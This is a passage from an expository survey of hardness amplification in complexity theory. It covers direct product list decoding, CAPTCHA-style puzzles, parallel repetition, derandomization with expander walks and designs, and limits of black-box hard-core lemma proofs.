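A uniform algorithm also faces an ambiguity that more computation cannot remove. Let ε now be the fraction of k-tuples on which the solver gets every value right, and suppose ε is 0.1. The solver could split the k-tuples into ten equal parts and answer each part according to a different one of ten unrelated functions. It would then be right on a tenth of the tuples for each function. An algorithm that sees only the solver cannot tell which of the ten is f, so at best it can return a list of about 1/ε candidates.

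Luca Trevisan connected this with error-correcting codes. The table of f's values on all k-tuples is an encoding of f, and the answers of a solver that is right on a fraction ε of the tuples form a badly corrupted copy of that table. Recovering f from the copy is list decoding, which means finding a short list that contains the original message when there is too much corruption to identify it uniquely. The decoding is approximate, because the recovered function may still be wrong on a fraction δ of inputs.

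In 2003 Trevisan reduced the advice in Impagliazzo's hard-core proof and obtained a first uniform result for NP. If every efficient uniform algorithm fails on at least a fraction 1/(log n)^c of the inputs of some NP problem, then there is an NP problem that no such algorithm solves with accuracy above 3/4 + 1/(log n)^c. His later theorem, described in the previous section, assumes much less and lowers the accuracy bound to nearly one half. *Uniform hardness amplification in NP via monotone codes* reaches the same bound by combining a direct product lemma with a second monotone code, for which only brute-force decoding is known.

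The list size determines how much advice remains. The older proofs for circuits correspond to lists whose length is exponential in 1/ε. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets gave the first efficient decoder with a list of polynomial length in *Approximate list-decoding of direct product codes and uniform hardness amplification* (2006). They took a random set of k inputs that the solver answered correctly and used it to check the solver's answers on other sets. Two sets chosen independently from a large domain almost never overlap, so this worked directly only when the domain had fewer than about k² inputs. They had to enlarge the domain in many rounds, which complicated the algorithm and weakened its parameters.

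### The decoding algorithm

The 2008 paper, written with Wigderson, removed the rounds by choosing sets that are certain to overlap. The algorithm receives a solver C′ that gets all k values right on at least an ε fraction of the sets of k inputs.

1. Draw a random set B₀ of k inputs and run C′ on it.
2. Pick a random half of B₀, called A, and keep the answers on A as a reference.
3. To compute f on a new input x, draw a random set B of k inputs that contains A and x, and run C′ on B.
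4. If the answers on A differ from the reference, discard B and return to step 3. Otherwise, output the answer that C′ gave for x.
5. Give up on x after 100·ln(1/δ)/ε attempts.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit in step 5 is about 3,000 attempts. The algorithm outputs the first answer that passes the check, not the majority answer. A majority vote over a few random sets containing x needs no reference, but it is reliable only when the solver is right on more than 90 per cent of the sets.

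Oded Goldreich, commenting on the work of Impagliazzo and colleagues, found it striking that their method needs no labelled examples of f. A single run of the solver produces the whole reference. With probability ε, that run is right on every input, so the reference consists of true values of f.

A correct reference is useful because sets with many wrong answers rarely pass the check. Suppose C′ gives m wrong answers on some set B that contains A. Given B, A is a random half of it, and B passes only if all m errors fall outside A. This happens with probability at most 2^−m, which is less than one in a million for 20 errors. Sets on which C′ is entirely right always pass, and for a typical correct reference they make up at least a fraction ε/2 of the sets containing A. Most of the accepted sets therefore have at most about log(1/ε) errors out of k, and the answer for x is wrong with probability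 of order log(1/ε)/k.

No decoder can improve on that error rate by more than a constant factor. A solver that answers each of k inputs separately, using an algorithm that errs on a fraction δ of inputs, gets all k right with probability about e^(−δk). This equals ε when δ = ln(1/ε)/k, and a decoder cannot turn such a solver into an algorithm with a lower error rate than the one it was built from.

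The constants in the proof are large. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its conditions require k to be about 227,000, although a solver that handles each instance separately has only a 10 per cent chance of getting every answer right on 45 instances. The bound of 2^−m suggests that far fewer than 227,000 instances would be enough.

One run of the algorithm produces a good candidate with probability of order ε. The proof gives at least ε/4, multiplied by 3/4 to account for fixing the candidate's random choices. With ε = 0.1, 74 runs give a list that contains a good candidate at least three quarters of the time. The ambiguity between functions means that any such list needs at least ten candidates. Identifying a good candidate among the 74 takes seven bits of advice. In general, the advice has length log(1/ε) plus a constant, and it may depend on the algorithm's coin tosses but not on x.

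An algorithm that can get correct values of f on random inputs doesn't even need these bits, because it can test the candidates, as Prairie and Tan's booster does. Impagliazzo and colleagues add that in many complexity classes, including NP and PSPACE (the problems solvable with polynomial memory), a short list of candidates is as good as a unique answer for amplifying hardness. They left open whether their decoder could improve Trevisan's uniform result for NP.

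### The same list for parity

The algorithm also gives a uniform XOR lemma. Given a predictor for the parity of f on random subsets of k inputs, the Goldreich–Levin method yields a solver that sometimes gets all k values of f right, and the decoder can then be applied to this solver. As Akbari states the lemma, a predictor with correlation ε can be converted into a list of order 1/ε² circuits, one of which is correct on more than a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, as long as ε is at least about e^(−δk).

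The list is longer than for the direct product because one bit can agree with many functions at once. For example, a predictor that outputs the majority of the parities of 101 randomly chosen functions agrees with each parity about 54 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.08. The squares of a predictor's correlations with unrelated parities add up to at most about 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.08 with at most about 157 of them.

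### Allowing a few mistakes

Requiring every answer to be right is a poor way to tell good solvers from bad ones, because good solvers fail too. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2007), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, give the example of a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. Suppose a person reads each image correctly 90 per cent of the time and a program does so 50 per cent of the time. With 30 images, the program almost never reads them all correctly, but the person does so only 4.2 per cent of the time.

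If the website sets a threshold and accepts anyone with at least 23 right answers out of 30, the person passes 99.2 per cent of the time and the program 0.26 per cent. This calculation assumes that the program reads each image separately. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets proved that a program gains little by working on all the images jointly, because its chance of passing still falls exponentially with the number of images, though the rate they can guarantee is slower than in this calculation.

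The theorem covers weakly verifiable puzzles, which Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Michael Steiner introduced in 2005. The maker of such a puzzle can check an answer, but the solver may not be able to. In a CAPTCHA, for example, the website has the original letters, but a program reading the distorted ones cannot confirm its guess. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner proved that if no efficient solver succeeds on one puzzle with probability above p, then none solves all of k independent puzzles with probability noticeably above p^k.

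The argument for two instances requires companion inputs with known answers. Their setting needs no advice because the attacker can make these companions itself. To solve a given puzzle, it hides the puzzle among the companions, runs the joint solver, and accepts the solver's answer to the puzzle if the answers to the companions are correct. Dodis, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *Security amplification for interactive cryptographic primitives*, extended this kind of result to digital signatures and message authentication codes, where an attacker may see valid signatures on other messages before trying to forge one. Lanzenberger and Maurer (2021), in *Direct Product Hardness Amplification*, later gave a simpler and more general theorem for such games, with concrete bounds close to the best possible.

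The 2008 decoder also works if, on a fraction ε of the sets, C′ is right on all but a small fraction δ′ of the k inputs. The reference may then contain errors, so the algorithm accepts a set if the answers C′ gives on A differ from the reference in at most a fraction 4δ′ of places. A set with many more errors than that still fails the check with high probability. The candidates have an error rate of order δ′, provided δ′ is at least of order log(1/ε)/k. In 2008, Impagliazzo and colleagues left open the problem of proving a uniform theorem with the sharp thresholds of the CAPTCHA result.

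### When the instances share a budget

The circuit theorem applies only to a joint solver with fewer gates than the assumption allows for a single instance. Shaltiel's *Towards proving strong direct product theorems* shows that a solver whose resources grow with the number of instances can do better than the product bound in every reasonable model of computation. Even if T units of some resource give success probability at most p on one instance, kT units can give more than p^k on k instances, because the solver can divide them unevenly.

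A small example in query complexity shows the problem. Each input is a flag followed by 100 random bits, and the flag is on for 10 per cent of inputs. The function is the parity of the 100 bits if the flag is on, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that may read only 100 positions cannot read both the flag and all the bits, so it guesses on flagged inputs and is right 95 per cent of the time.

Given 44 instances and 4,400 looks, the algorithm first reads the 44 flags. That leaves 4,356 looks, enough to read all the bits of 43 flagged instances. It fails only if all 44 flags are on, which has probability 10^−44. The algorithm is therefore almost always right on all 44 instances, whereas the hoped-for upper bound on that probability was 10.5 per cent.

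The saving comes from the easy instances, which need one look each and leave the rest of their allowance unused. Shaltiel proved that the ideal bound holds for "fair" query algorithms, which must use the same number of looks on every instance. The example also stops being a counterexample if we count the average number of looks instead of the maximum. An algorithm that is always right on one instance looks at 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 positions on average. 44 instances therefore take 484 looks on average, so we would expect 4,400 to be enough.

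Another way to avoid this problem is to require the algorithm to succeed on the hardest inputs, so that it cannot use fewer queries on easy instances and more on hard ones. Ben-David and Blais (2025), in *Direct Product Theorems for Randomized Query Complexity*, prove strong theorems of this type, including versions that allow some mistakes. They define a measure of difficulty called the "discounted score", whose value for many copies of a function follows directly from its value for one. The same strategy gave the XOR lemma for quantum queries.

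### When the instances can be played against each other

The theorem for puzzles applies to exchanges with a single question and a single answer. In longer exchanges, a cheating party can sometimes arrange to either succeed in every repetition or fail in every repetition, so repetition doesn't reduce its chance of success.

An interactive argument is a conversation in which a prover with limited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. Its error is the chance that a cheating prover gets the verifier to accept a false claim. In parallel repetition, k copies of the conversation run at once, and the verifier accepts only if every copy succeeds. In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor (1997) give four-round protocols for which this does not reduce the error at all. They remark that people had taken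 for granted that it would reduce an error of 1/2 to 1/2^k.

In a talk, Haitner (2009) explained the attack with locked safes. The verifier locks a random bit b in a safe and sends it to the prover, who must reply with a different locked safe. The verifier then opens the first safe, the prover opens the second, and the verifier accepts if the two bits are equal. A prover who cannot see into the verifier's safe has to guess b and succeeds half the time.

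With two verifiers at once, the cheating prover sends each verifier's safe to the other. When the verifiers open their own safes, the prover learns how to open the ones it passed on. Both verifiers then compare b₁ with b₂ and accept if the bits are equal, which happens half the time. The prover still fools each verifier with probability 1/2, but it always fools both or neither.

The earlier proof fails here because the attacker in one copy depends on a secret that the verifier of the other copy reveals later. In the real protocol the safes are cryptographic commitments, which are messages that fix a value without disclosing it. Someone attacking a single conversation would have to simulate the second verifier while holding a safe they cannot open. Running the copies one after another prevents the exchange but takes more rounds.

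Bellare and colleagues needed a different protocol for each number of repetitions k, whose total message length grows with k. This left open the possibility that every fixed protocol improves once k is large enough. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, ruled this out with a single eight-round protocol whose error stays above a constant for every polynomial number of repetitions.

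Parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially in interactive proofs, which hold against provers with unlimited computing power. It also works for arguments with three messages and for those in which the verifier sends only random coins. For other arguments, Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* shows that repetition works if the verifier has a small probability of stopping and accepting after each round. This change makes a single copy slightly easier to cheat, but it lets an attacker on one copy treat the other copies it cannot simulate as if their verifiers had stopped.

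### Solving many search problems at once

As with the XOR lemma, the size bounds shrink as ε falls. In the usual theorem, a circuit with success probability ε above the main term must have more than about εs/ln(1/ε) gates. Once ε is below 1/s, the theorem gives no useful bound, however many instances there are. Drucker's *Nondeterministic Direct Product Reductions and the Success Probability of SAT Solvers* proves much better size bounds under the stronger assumption that f is mildly hard even for nondeterministic circuits, which may use a guessed certificate. The direct product is then extremely hard for probabilistic circuits that are only polynomially smaller.

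In *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, Ilango and Lombardi (2025) proved a nearly ideal bound for a central problem, k-fold SAT. The solver receives k satisfiable circuits, each with n input bits, and has to find an input for each circuit that makes it output 1. Trying T random inputs on each circuit succeeds with probability about (T/2^n)^k. For two circuits with 40 input bits and a million tries on each, that is about one in a trillion. They prove, under two assumptions, that no probabilistic algorithm does much better in the worst case.

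- Proving that a circuit never outputs 1 takes nearly 2^n steps in the worst case, even for a nondeterministic circuit.
- Strong cryptography exists, including indistinguishability obfuscation. This is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of equal size that compute the same function.

Ilango and Lombardi turn a good solver into short proofs that a circuit φ has no solution. They modify φ so that it also outputs 1 on i inputs of their choice, the decoy solutions, and give the solver k copies of the new circuit. They scramble the copies, so they can assume that the solver picks at random among the solutions and that its success probability depends only on how many there are.

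If φ has no solution of its own, every successful answer consists of decoys. If φ has one, the solver sometimes finds it instead, so with nine decoys and k = 2, only 81 per cent of successful answers consist entirely of decoys. The solver might mask this difference by succeeding more often when there is an extra solution. But to mask it for every number of decoys i, its success probability would have to grow like i^k from its starting value ε, and would exceed 1 once i reached about ε^(−1/k). So for some i below roughly that size, the answers are all decoys noticeably more often when φ has no solution.

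It remains to prove that an event is slightly more likely than it would otherwise be. Telling a fair coin from one with heads probability 1/2 + η takes about 1/η² tosses, which is too many here. A nondeterministic proof can instead give the location of a run of about 1/η heads in a long record of tosses. If the record has a suitable length, the biased coin almost certainly produces such a run and the fair coin almost never does, so checking the proof requires reading only about 1/η tosses.

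The resulting proof that φ has no solution has size about T/ε^(1/k) for a solver that runs in time T. By the first assumption, this size is nearly 2^n or more, so ε is at most about (T/2^n)^k. Ilango and Lombardi then use obfuscation again to build a family of one-way functions for which inverting k outputs at once is as hard as this bound allows. The same result cannot hold for every one-way function, because researchers had already constructed families for which inverting k independent challenges is no harder, in this quantitative sense, than inverting one.

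## Saving randomness with correlated instances

The XOR lemma uses k independent instances, so if f takes n bits of input, the new function takes kn bits. Suppose n = 100 and f has a hard-core set H that contains 10 per cent of all inputs. As before, the probability that 44 independent instances all miss H is 0.97 per cent. Drawing these instances takes 4,400 random bits, which together form the new function's input.

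The longer input matters because complexity theorists measure hardness against input length. Healy and colleagues work through the case k = n, where the new function has N = n² input bits. If f is hard for circuits of size 2^Ω(n), the lemma guarantees hardness of the new function only for circuits of size 2^Ω(√N).

The difference matters for derandomization. A deterministic algorithm can replace a randomized one by running it on the output of a pseudorandom generator for every possible seed and taking the most common answer. To supply a million random bits, the generator needs a function that is hard for circuits of at least about a million gates. Ignoring constants, a function that is hard for circuits of size 2^N needs N = 20 input bits, which gives about a million seeds. A function that is hard only for circuits of size 2^√N needs N = 400, which gives 2^400 seeds, too many to try. The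 lecture notes *Derandomization from Worst-Case Assumptions* (2006) therefore get only quasi-polynomial time, roughly m^(log m) for m random bits, from the XOR lemma with independent instances.

Impagliazzo and Wigderson (1997), in *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits*, show that the lemma doesn't need full independence. They stretch a short seed into many correlated instances by combining a walk on an expander graph with a combinatorial design.

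### A walk that keeps finding the hard set

An expander is a graph that has few edges but is well connected. Here it has one vertex for each of the 2^100 inputs, and each vertex has 16 neighbours. The walk starts at a random vertex and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, and the vertices it visits are the instances. Choosing the start takes 100 random bits, and each step takes four. The graph is too large to store, but in explicit constructions a fast algorithm can compute the neighbours of any vertex.

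Consecutive instances are strongly correlated, so the walk might stay outside H for a long time. How long depends on λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the graph's transition matrix in absolute value, which lies between 0 and 1. If λ were 0, every step would land on a fresh uniform vertex, which would be outside H with probability 0.9. If λ is 1, the walk may never reach H. By the standard hitting bound, which appears in surveys such as Vadhan's *Pseudorandomness*, a walk that visits t vertices misses H entirely with probability at most 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1λ)^(t−1).

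The best large 16-regular graphs have λ close to 2√15/16, or about 0.484, so each step multiplies the bound by 0.948 instead of 0.9. The bound falls below 1 per cent at 86 vertices. The walk therefore needs about twice as many instances as independent sampling but uses 100 + 85 × 4 = 440 random bits instead of 4,400.

### Why hitting the set is not enough

The XOR lemma's proof also has to isolate one instance by fixing all the others. In a walk, fixing the vertices before and after x_i leaves at most 16 possible values for x_i, the common neighbours of those vertices. A circuit can store the value of f on 16 known inputs, so predicting f on them doesn't contradict the hardness of f.

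The earlier example of inputs used twice showed that frequent hits do not guarantee a hard parity, so the gap is not just a weakness of the proof.

### Overlaps small enough for tables

A design solves the isolation problem. It is a family of size-n subsets S_1, …, S_k of the positions in a random seed, any two of which share few positions. Instance i consists of the seed bits at the positions in S_i. Noam Nisan and Wigderson introduced this method for building pseudorandom generators.

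To isolate x_i, we fix every seed bit outside S_i. The instance x_i is still uniformly distributed, and every other instance depends only on the bits it shares with x_i. An instance that shares ten bits has only 1,024 possible values, so a circuit can hold a table of f on all of them. With 86 instances and overlaps of ten, the tables for the other 85 have 87,040 entries in total. These tables replace the constants that the proof for independent instances builds into the circuit.

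One design arranges the seed bits in a 101 × 101 grid and takes each subset to be a line y = ax + b, calculated modulo 101. This gives 10,201 subsets of 101 positions, and any two share at most one position because two different lines of this kind meet in at most one point. The 10,201-bit seed is too long to save randomness with 44 instances, but it serves all 10,201 lines, and that many independent instances would need over a million bits. The general version that Healy and colleagues use has a seed of order n² and overlaps of at most log k.

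A shorter seed makes the subsets overlap more. If we choose subsets of 100 positions at random from a seed of 1,000, two of them share ten positions on average. With a seed whose length is a constant multiple of n, the overlaps can be kept to a small constant fraction of n. The tables then have size 2^(γn) for some small γ, and the proof can tolerate this if f is hard for circuits of exponential size.

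Small overlaps between the subsets do not guarantee that the instances hit H. Suppose that all k subsets contain the same three seed positions, and that these always supply the first three bits of each instance. Let f be a random function on inputs that start with 000 and 0 on all others. The inputs that start with 000 form the hard-core set, with density 12.5 per cent. If the three shared bits are not all 0, every instance misses the set, so a circuit that always outputs 0 predicts the parity with probability 7/8 + 1/16, or 93.75 per cent. It does equally well on a single instance, so adding instances does not make the parity harder to predict.

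Hirahara and Shimizu (2022), in *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets*, avoid this by requiring some of the subsets to be disjoint, since disjoint subsets give independent instances. A 1,000-bit seed contains at most ten disjoint subsets of 100 bits, and ten independent instances all fall outside H 35 per cent of the time.

### Adding the two together

Impagliazzo and Wigderson XOR the outputs of the walk and the design. Instance i is v_i ⊕ z_i, where v_i is the i-th vertex of the walk and z_i is the part of a separate design seed indexed by S_i. Each construction keeps its useful property when the other is held fixed.

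If we fix the walk, each instance is a design instance XORed with a known string. The overlaps are unchanged, so the table argument still works. If we fix the design seed instead, instance i lies in H exactly when v_i lies in a copy of H shifted by the string z_i. These copies have the same density as H but are different sets, so the walk must hit a set that changes from step to step. Healy (2006) calls this the "strong hitting property" in *Randomness-Efficient Sampling within NC1*. The bound above also holds in this case.

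The rest follows the proof of O'Donnell's rule. The tables ensure that a small circuit can barely distinguish the values of f on H from coin tosses.

In the example, the design seed takes 1,000 bits and the walk takes 440, for a total of 1,440, about a third of what independent sampling needs. The saving grows with n. For n = 1,000 and a probability of 10^−20 of missing H, independent sampling takes 438 instances and 438,000 bits. A walk takes 869 instances and 4,472 bits, and a design seed of 10,000 bits brings the total to 14,472. The average overlap is then 100 bits, so the tables have about 2^100 entries. The proof is therefore useful only if f is hard for circuits much larger than 2^100.

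### From one hard problem to P = BPP

Impagliazzo and Wigderson used correlated instances to prove that P = BPP if some problem in E needs circuits of size 2^Ω(n). E is the class of yes/no problems solvable in time 2^O(n). Nobody has proved that E contains such a problem.

They start from a function that every circuit of that size gets wrong on at least one input. Sudan and colleagues describe the amplification in three phases. The first encodes the function as a polynomial over a finite field, which makes it hard on a small fraction of inputs. The second raises this fraction to a constant, and the third applies the XOR lemma with correlated instances. The final function has O(n) input bits, and no circuit of size 2^Ω(n) has an advantage above 2^−Ω(n).

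A design then turns this function into a generator, with each output bit being the function's value on a different subset of the seed's bits. If an observer could distinguish the output from random bits, some circuit could predict one output bit from the earlier ones. Tables could supply those earlier bits, so a small circuit could predict the hard function. Since a seed of length O(log m) suffices for m output bits, a deterministic algorithm can try every seed in polynomial time. Sudan and colleagues later proved the same theorem without the XOR lemma, by decoding a badly corrupted encoding of the function.

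### When the shared part is large but simple

The amplified functions in these constructions are artificial. Hirahara and Shimizu asked for which natural problems mild hardness implies extreme hardness of the same problem.

The main example is the parity of the number of triangles in a random graph. The vertices form three groups of n, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability 1/2. If n = 700, each group can be split into seven blocks of 100. Choosing one block from each group gives 7³ = 343 smaller graphs of the same kind. Every triangle lies in exactly one of them, so the parity for the whole graph is the XOR of their 343 triangle parities.

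These instances overlap heavily. Two smaller graphs that agree in two of their three blocks share 10,000 possible edges, so a table of the other graph's triangle parity for every setting of those edges would need 2^10,000 entries. A small circuit can compute the parity instead. Once we fix all the other edges, each shared edge would complete a known number of triangles, and the parity is the XOR of the shared edges for which this number is odd. Hirahara and Shimizu call such a family of subsets a "computational design".

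The argument also needs some instances that share no edges. If the blocks are numbered 0 to 6, the choices (i, j, i + j mod 7) give 49 such graphs, because any two of these choices agree in at most one block. If the hard-core set has density 10 per cent, there is a 0.6 per cent chance that it contains none of the 49 graphs.

Replacing tables with circuits that compute f creates a further difficulty. When the proof replaces values on H with coin tosses, the circuit must determine which of the other instances lie in H. A table can store this information, but a circuit that only computes f does not provide it. Reingold and colleagues had shown that some hard functions have no hard-core set that small circuits can recognise. One example is a random function that equals 1 on a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, because it is nearly as unbalanced on any dense set that small circuits can recognise.

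Hirahara and Shimizu therefore proved that every mildly hard function f has a "feasible" hard-core set, which remains hard even for circuits that may query whether an input q belongs to it, provided that they can already compute f(q). The proof uses boosting, where q's membership in the set in a given round depends on how many earlier circuits were right on q. Anyone who knows f(q) can determine this by running those circuits and counting. Hirahara and Shimizu explain that Nisan's minimax proof does not extend to this setting.

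For triangles, any circuit of size s with accuracy 1/2 + δ on random graphs, for a constant δ > 0, yields a randomized circuit of size O(s + n²) that is right on every graph with probability at least 2/3. The last step, from most graphs to every graph, uses earlier work by Enric Boix-Adserà, Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler and by Goldreich.

The constant hidden in O(s + n²) is enormous. The general theorem loses a factor of k^O(k²/ε²) in circuit size, which for k = 343 and ε = 0.1 has about 30 million digits even if the constant in the exponent is 1. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows with the size of the graph, but it gives no useful bound for any graph that a computer could store. It also applies only to circuits, because a uniform algorithm may be unable to find the facts that the proof builds into the circuit.

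### Counting the triangles themselves

Shimizu and Yasunaga (2026), in *Hardness Amplification Beyond Boolean Functions*, moved from the parity of the number of triangles to the exact number, in random graphs where each edge is present with a fixed probability. If a circuit of size s counts the triangles exactly with probability α, then a randomized circuit of size about (s + n²)·log(1/α)/α², ignoring further logarithms, is right on every graph with probability at least 2/3. For α = 0.1, the factor log(1/α)/α² is about 230. Earlier reductions of this kind needed a solver that was right on nearly all graphs, or at least on a large constant fraction of them.

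The proof shows that the second circuit exists but gives no efficient way to build it from the first. It is also not known how small α can be. On graphs with 1,000 vertices and edge probability 1/2, a circuit that always answers the average count, 20,770,875, is right with probability on the order of one in a million.

The main tool is an XOR lemma for functions whose values are numbers modulo a prime p, with addition in place of XOR. If f is mildly hard, then no small circuit can predict the sum of its values on enough independent instances with probability noticeably above 1/p. The modulus has to be prime because, for example, a random function with values 0 and 2 modulo 4 is hard to predict, but any sum of its values is also 0 or 2, so guessing one of the two is right half the time however many instances we add.

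### Which correlations do harm

Correlated instances must keep two properties that independence provides in the XOR proof. First, for every possible H, the instances must rarely all miss it. Second, when any one instance varies, a small circuit must still be able to compute f on all the others. Sharing part of the input preserves the second property if the shared part is short enough for the circuit to use a table, or if f depends on it in a simple way, as in the triangle problem. But even three shared bits can break the first property if they are the same three for every instance and determine whether an input is hard.

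Independence within small groups of instances is not enough to meet the second condition. Let f be an XOR of ANDs, each of at most ten of the 100 input bits. There are about 19 trillion such ANDs, and any two different functions of this form disagree on at least 1/1,024 of inputs. A counting argument then shows that some of these functions are at least mildly hard for all circuits of 100 billion gates. Drawing a random input and eleven random shifts takes 1,200 random bits. XORing the input with the XOR of each subset of the shifts gives 2,048 instances, any three of which are independent.

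For a fixed shift b, f(x) ⊕ f(x ⊕ b) is an XOR of ANDs of at most nine bits, because the ten-bit terms cancel. Each further shift lowers this maximum by one, and after eleven shifts nothing is left, so the parity of f on all the instances is always 0. When we fix the shifts and let one instance vary, the others vary with it, and f is as hard on each of them as on the first.

Only the first condition matters when the aim is to rerun a randomized algorithm on one input and take a majority vote. The sequences of coin tosses can then come from an expander walk alone, because the vote depends only on how many of them lead to a wrong answer. Healy proved that the fraction of bad steps in a walk stays close to its average, except with a probability that falls exponentially with the walk's length. The constants are worse than in the hitting bound. For an algorithm that errs a third of the time and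 a target error of 1 per cent, his bound requires about 13,300 steps on a 16-regular graph with λ = 0.484, while 83 independent runs are enough. A walk of this length saves random bits only if each run uses more than about 650 of them, and it takes 160 times as many runs.

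## What black-box amplification cannot do

Every known proof of the hard-core lemma loses circuit size. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, hardness against circuits of a billion gates becomes hardness against circuits of about 830,000 gates, even with the best boosting algorithm. Either the proofs lose more than necessary, or some functions lose this much hardness whatever proof we use. Proofs of the XOR lemma also lose circuit size, but the known limits there mostly apply to a type of proof, not to the lemma itself.

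### Proofs that use only the predictors' answers

Lu and colleagues call a proof of the hard-core lemma "strongly black-box" if it builds the accurate predictor by running q predictors from the class on the input x and applying a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, to their answers. The choice of predictors may depend on f in any way. But the rule cannot use x itself, run the predictors on other inputs or look inside them, and the proof has to work for every class of predictors. The boosting proofs all have this form. The final circuit contains q smaller circuits, so s′ can be at most s/q.

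Lu and colleagues proved that q must be at least of order log(1/δ)/γ². They take a random function f and many predictors, each of which is right on each input with probability 1/2 + 2γ, independently of the others. A set of inputs is hard-core for f only if every predictor's accuracy on it is below 1/2 + γ. With enough predictors, this is so unlikely for any fixed set that almost certainly no set of the required density is hard-core.

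An accurate predictor for f still needs many answers. On each input, the rule has q independent answers, each correct with probability 1/2 + 2γ, and it can do no better than take a majority vote. With γ = 0.1, each answer is correct 70 per cent of the time, and 15 answers reduce the error to about 5 per cent. With γ = 0.01, each is correct 52 per cent of the time, and reaching the same error takes about 1,700 answers. The algorithm of Barak and colleagues runs for about 1,200 rounds when γ = 0.1, so the bound matches its number of rounds only up to a constant factor.

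Lu and colleagues also studied "weakly black-box" proofs, which may use the predictors in any way and receive any advice. For a class of k predictors, such proofs need at least on the order of log(k)/γ bits of advice. Suppose there are 1,000 random predictors and f is the majority of some five of them. On each input, at least three of the five are right, so, as in the earlier example with three predictors, f has no hard-core measure for advantages below 0.1.

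The proof must therefore recover f, but it needs to know which five predictors to use. Two groups of five that share at most two members have majorities that disagree on about 36 per cent of inputs, so no single output is within 5 per cent of both. More than 1.6 million groups can be chosen so that no two share more than two members, so the proof needs at least 21 bits of advice to identify the right group. This is an obstacle to uniform versions of the lemma, because existing techniques can remove only about log n bits of advice.

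### A function that really loses its hardness

These results left open whether a different kind of proof could avoid the loss of size. Lu and colleagues thought that ruling this out would require circuit lower bounds far beyond current methods. Blanc and colleagues noticed that such bounds are needed only if the function must be explicit. They used a counting argument to show that a suitable function exists without identifying it.

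The argument begins with a simpler resource than circuit size, the number of input bits a function reads. A function that depends on at most r of its input bits is called an r-junta, and the hard-core lemma holds for juntas with the same loss factor of γ². The example is the majority of k bits.

Suppose k = 10,000. A predictor that reads only 5,000 of the bits can do no better than output the majority of those bits. The unread bits have the larger margin about half the time, and in half of those cases their majority is the opposite one. The predictor therefore errs on about 25 per cent of inputs, so majority is mildly hard for 5,000-juntas.

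However, every set containing half of all inputs is easy for some predictor that reads one bit. The hardest such set consists of the inputs with the smallest leads, which average about 32. With a lead of 32, 5,016 of the 10,000 bits agree with the majority. A randomly chosen bit is therefore right about 50.16 per cent of the time on this set, and at least one bit does as well as the average. So hardness for 5,000-juntas does not give a set of this density that is hard for 1-juntas at an advantage of 0.0016. For general k, one bit has an advantage γ of order 1/√k, while k/2 bits are not enough for high accuracy, so the loss in the number of bits is of order 1/γ².

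### From input bits to circuits

To get a result about circuits, Blanc and colleagues replaced each input bit with a function that is hard to compute. As in their sample-complexity bound, the input has k blocks of n bits, and F is the majority of f₁(X₁), …, f_k(X_k), where the fᵢ are different functions, each 0 and 1 equally often. A circuit of about 2^n/n gates can compute any one fᵢ and so get the small advantage that a single bit gives in predicting a majority. With 20-bit blocks, this takes about 52,000 gates, ignoring constants.

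High accuracy should take about k times as many gates, but this is difficult to prove because a circuit could compute all 10,000 functions roughly instead of computing half of them exactly and ignoring the others. Suppose its guess for each fᵢ has correlation αᵢ with that function. Blanc and colleagues show that the number of gates this strategy needs is governed by the sum of the αᵢ², because the probability that a fixed guess has correlation at least α with a random function of n bits is only about exp(−α²·2^n), ignoring constants.

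In the majority example, guessing all 10,000 functions with correlation 0.7 takes as much circuitry as computing 4,900 of them exactly, and both strategies give the right majority about 74.7 per cent of the time. For general combining functions, Blanc and colleagues prove that replacing rough guesses with a random selection of exact ones at most doubles the expected error. Each circuit is therefore close to so few of the possible functions F that there are not enough circuits much smaller than k·2^n/n to come close to every F. So at least one F is mildly hard for circuits of nearly that size, yet circuits about k times smaller can predict it on every dense set.

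The blocks must use different functions. Dietmar Uhlig proved that if they all use the same f, a circuit of about 2^n/n gates can compute all of F, which is about the size of a circuit for a single copy.

### Kumar's random juntas

Kumar found a much shorter proof. He picks m so that 2^m is about s·log s and lets f(x) be a random function of the first m bits of x. There are too few circuits of size s to approximate most such functions, so some f is δ-hard for size s for any δ below 0.49.

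A small circuit can still predict a random function g with some advantage. Divide the inputs of g into groups of 100 that agree on all but their last few bits. The 100 values in a group are coin tosses, so the more common value makes up about 54 per cent of them on average. A circuit that stores only this value for each group has an advantage of about 0.04, and its table is 100 times smaller than the full table of g. In general, groups of about 1/γ² inputs give advantage γ with a table smaller by a factor of 1/γ².

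This simple circuit might fail if someone chooses the weighting H after seeing f, since H could give the two values equal weight in every group. Kumar therefore XORs f with a pseudorandom pattern and predicts the result. Any four values of the pattern are independent, which is enough to ensure that in each group, with probability at least 2/11, the weights of the two values differ by about as much as they would with coin tosses. Since the pattern is chosen after H, H cannot be designed to balance the groups. Some fixed pattern then works well on H, and a circuit of about m² gates can compute it. Kumar also explains a construction by Alexander Andreev, Andrea Clementi and José Rolim that needs only about m gates.

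The function f is thus hard for circuits of size s, but under every distribution on its inputs, some circuit of size about γ²s has advantage γ. Kumar's result is stronger than that of Blanc and colleagues, which holds only for smooth distributions and gives an advantage that shrinks with δ. It also covers many more circuit sizes. For a fixed input length n, the theorem of Blanc and colleagues covers sizes from about 1/γ² to about 2^(γ²n)/(γ²n). With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, both ends of that range are about 100 gates. Kumar's result covers sizes up to about 2^n/n, if s is at least 1/γ^(2+c) for some constant c > 0.

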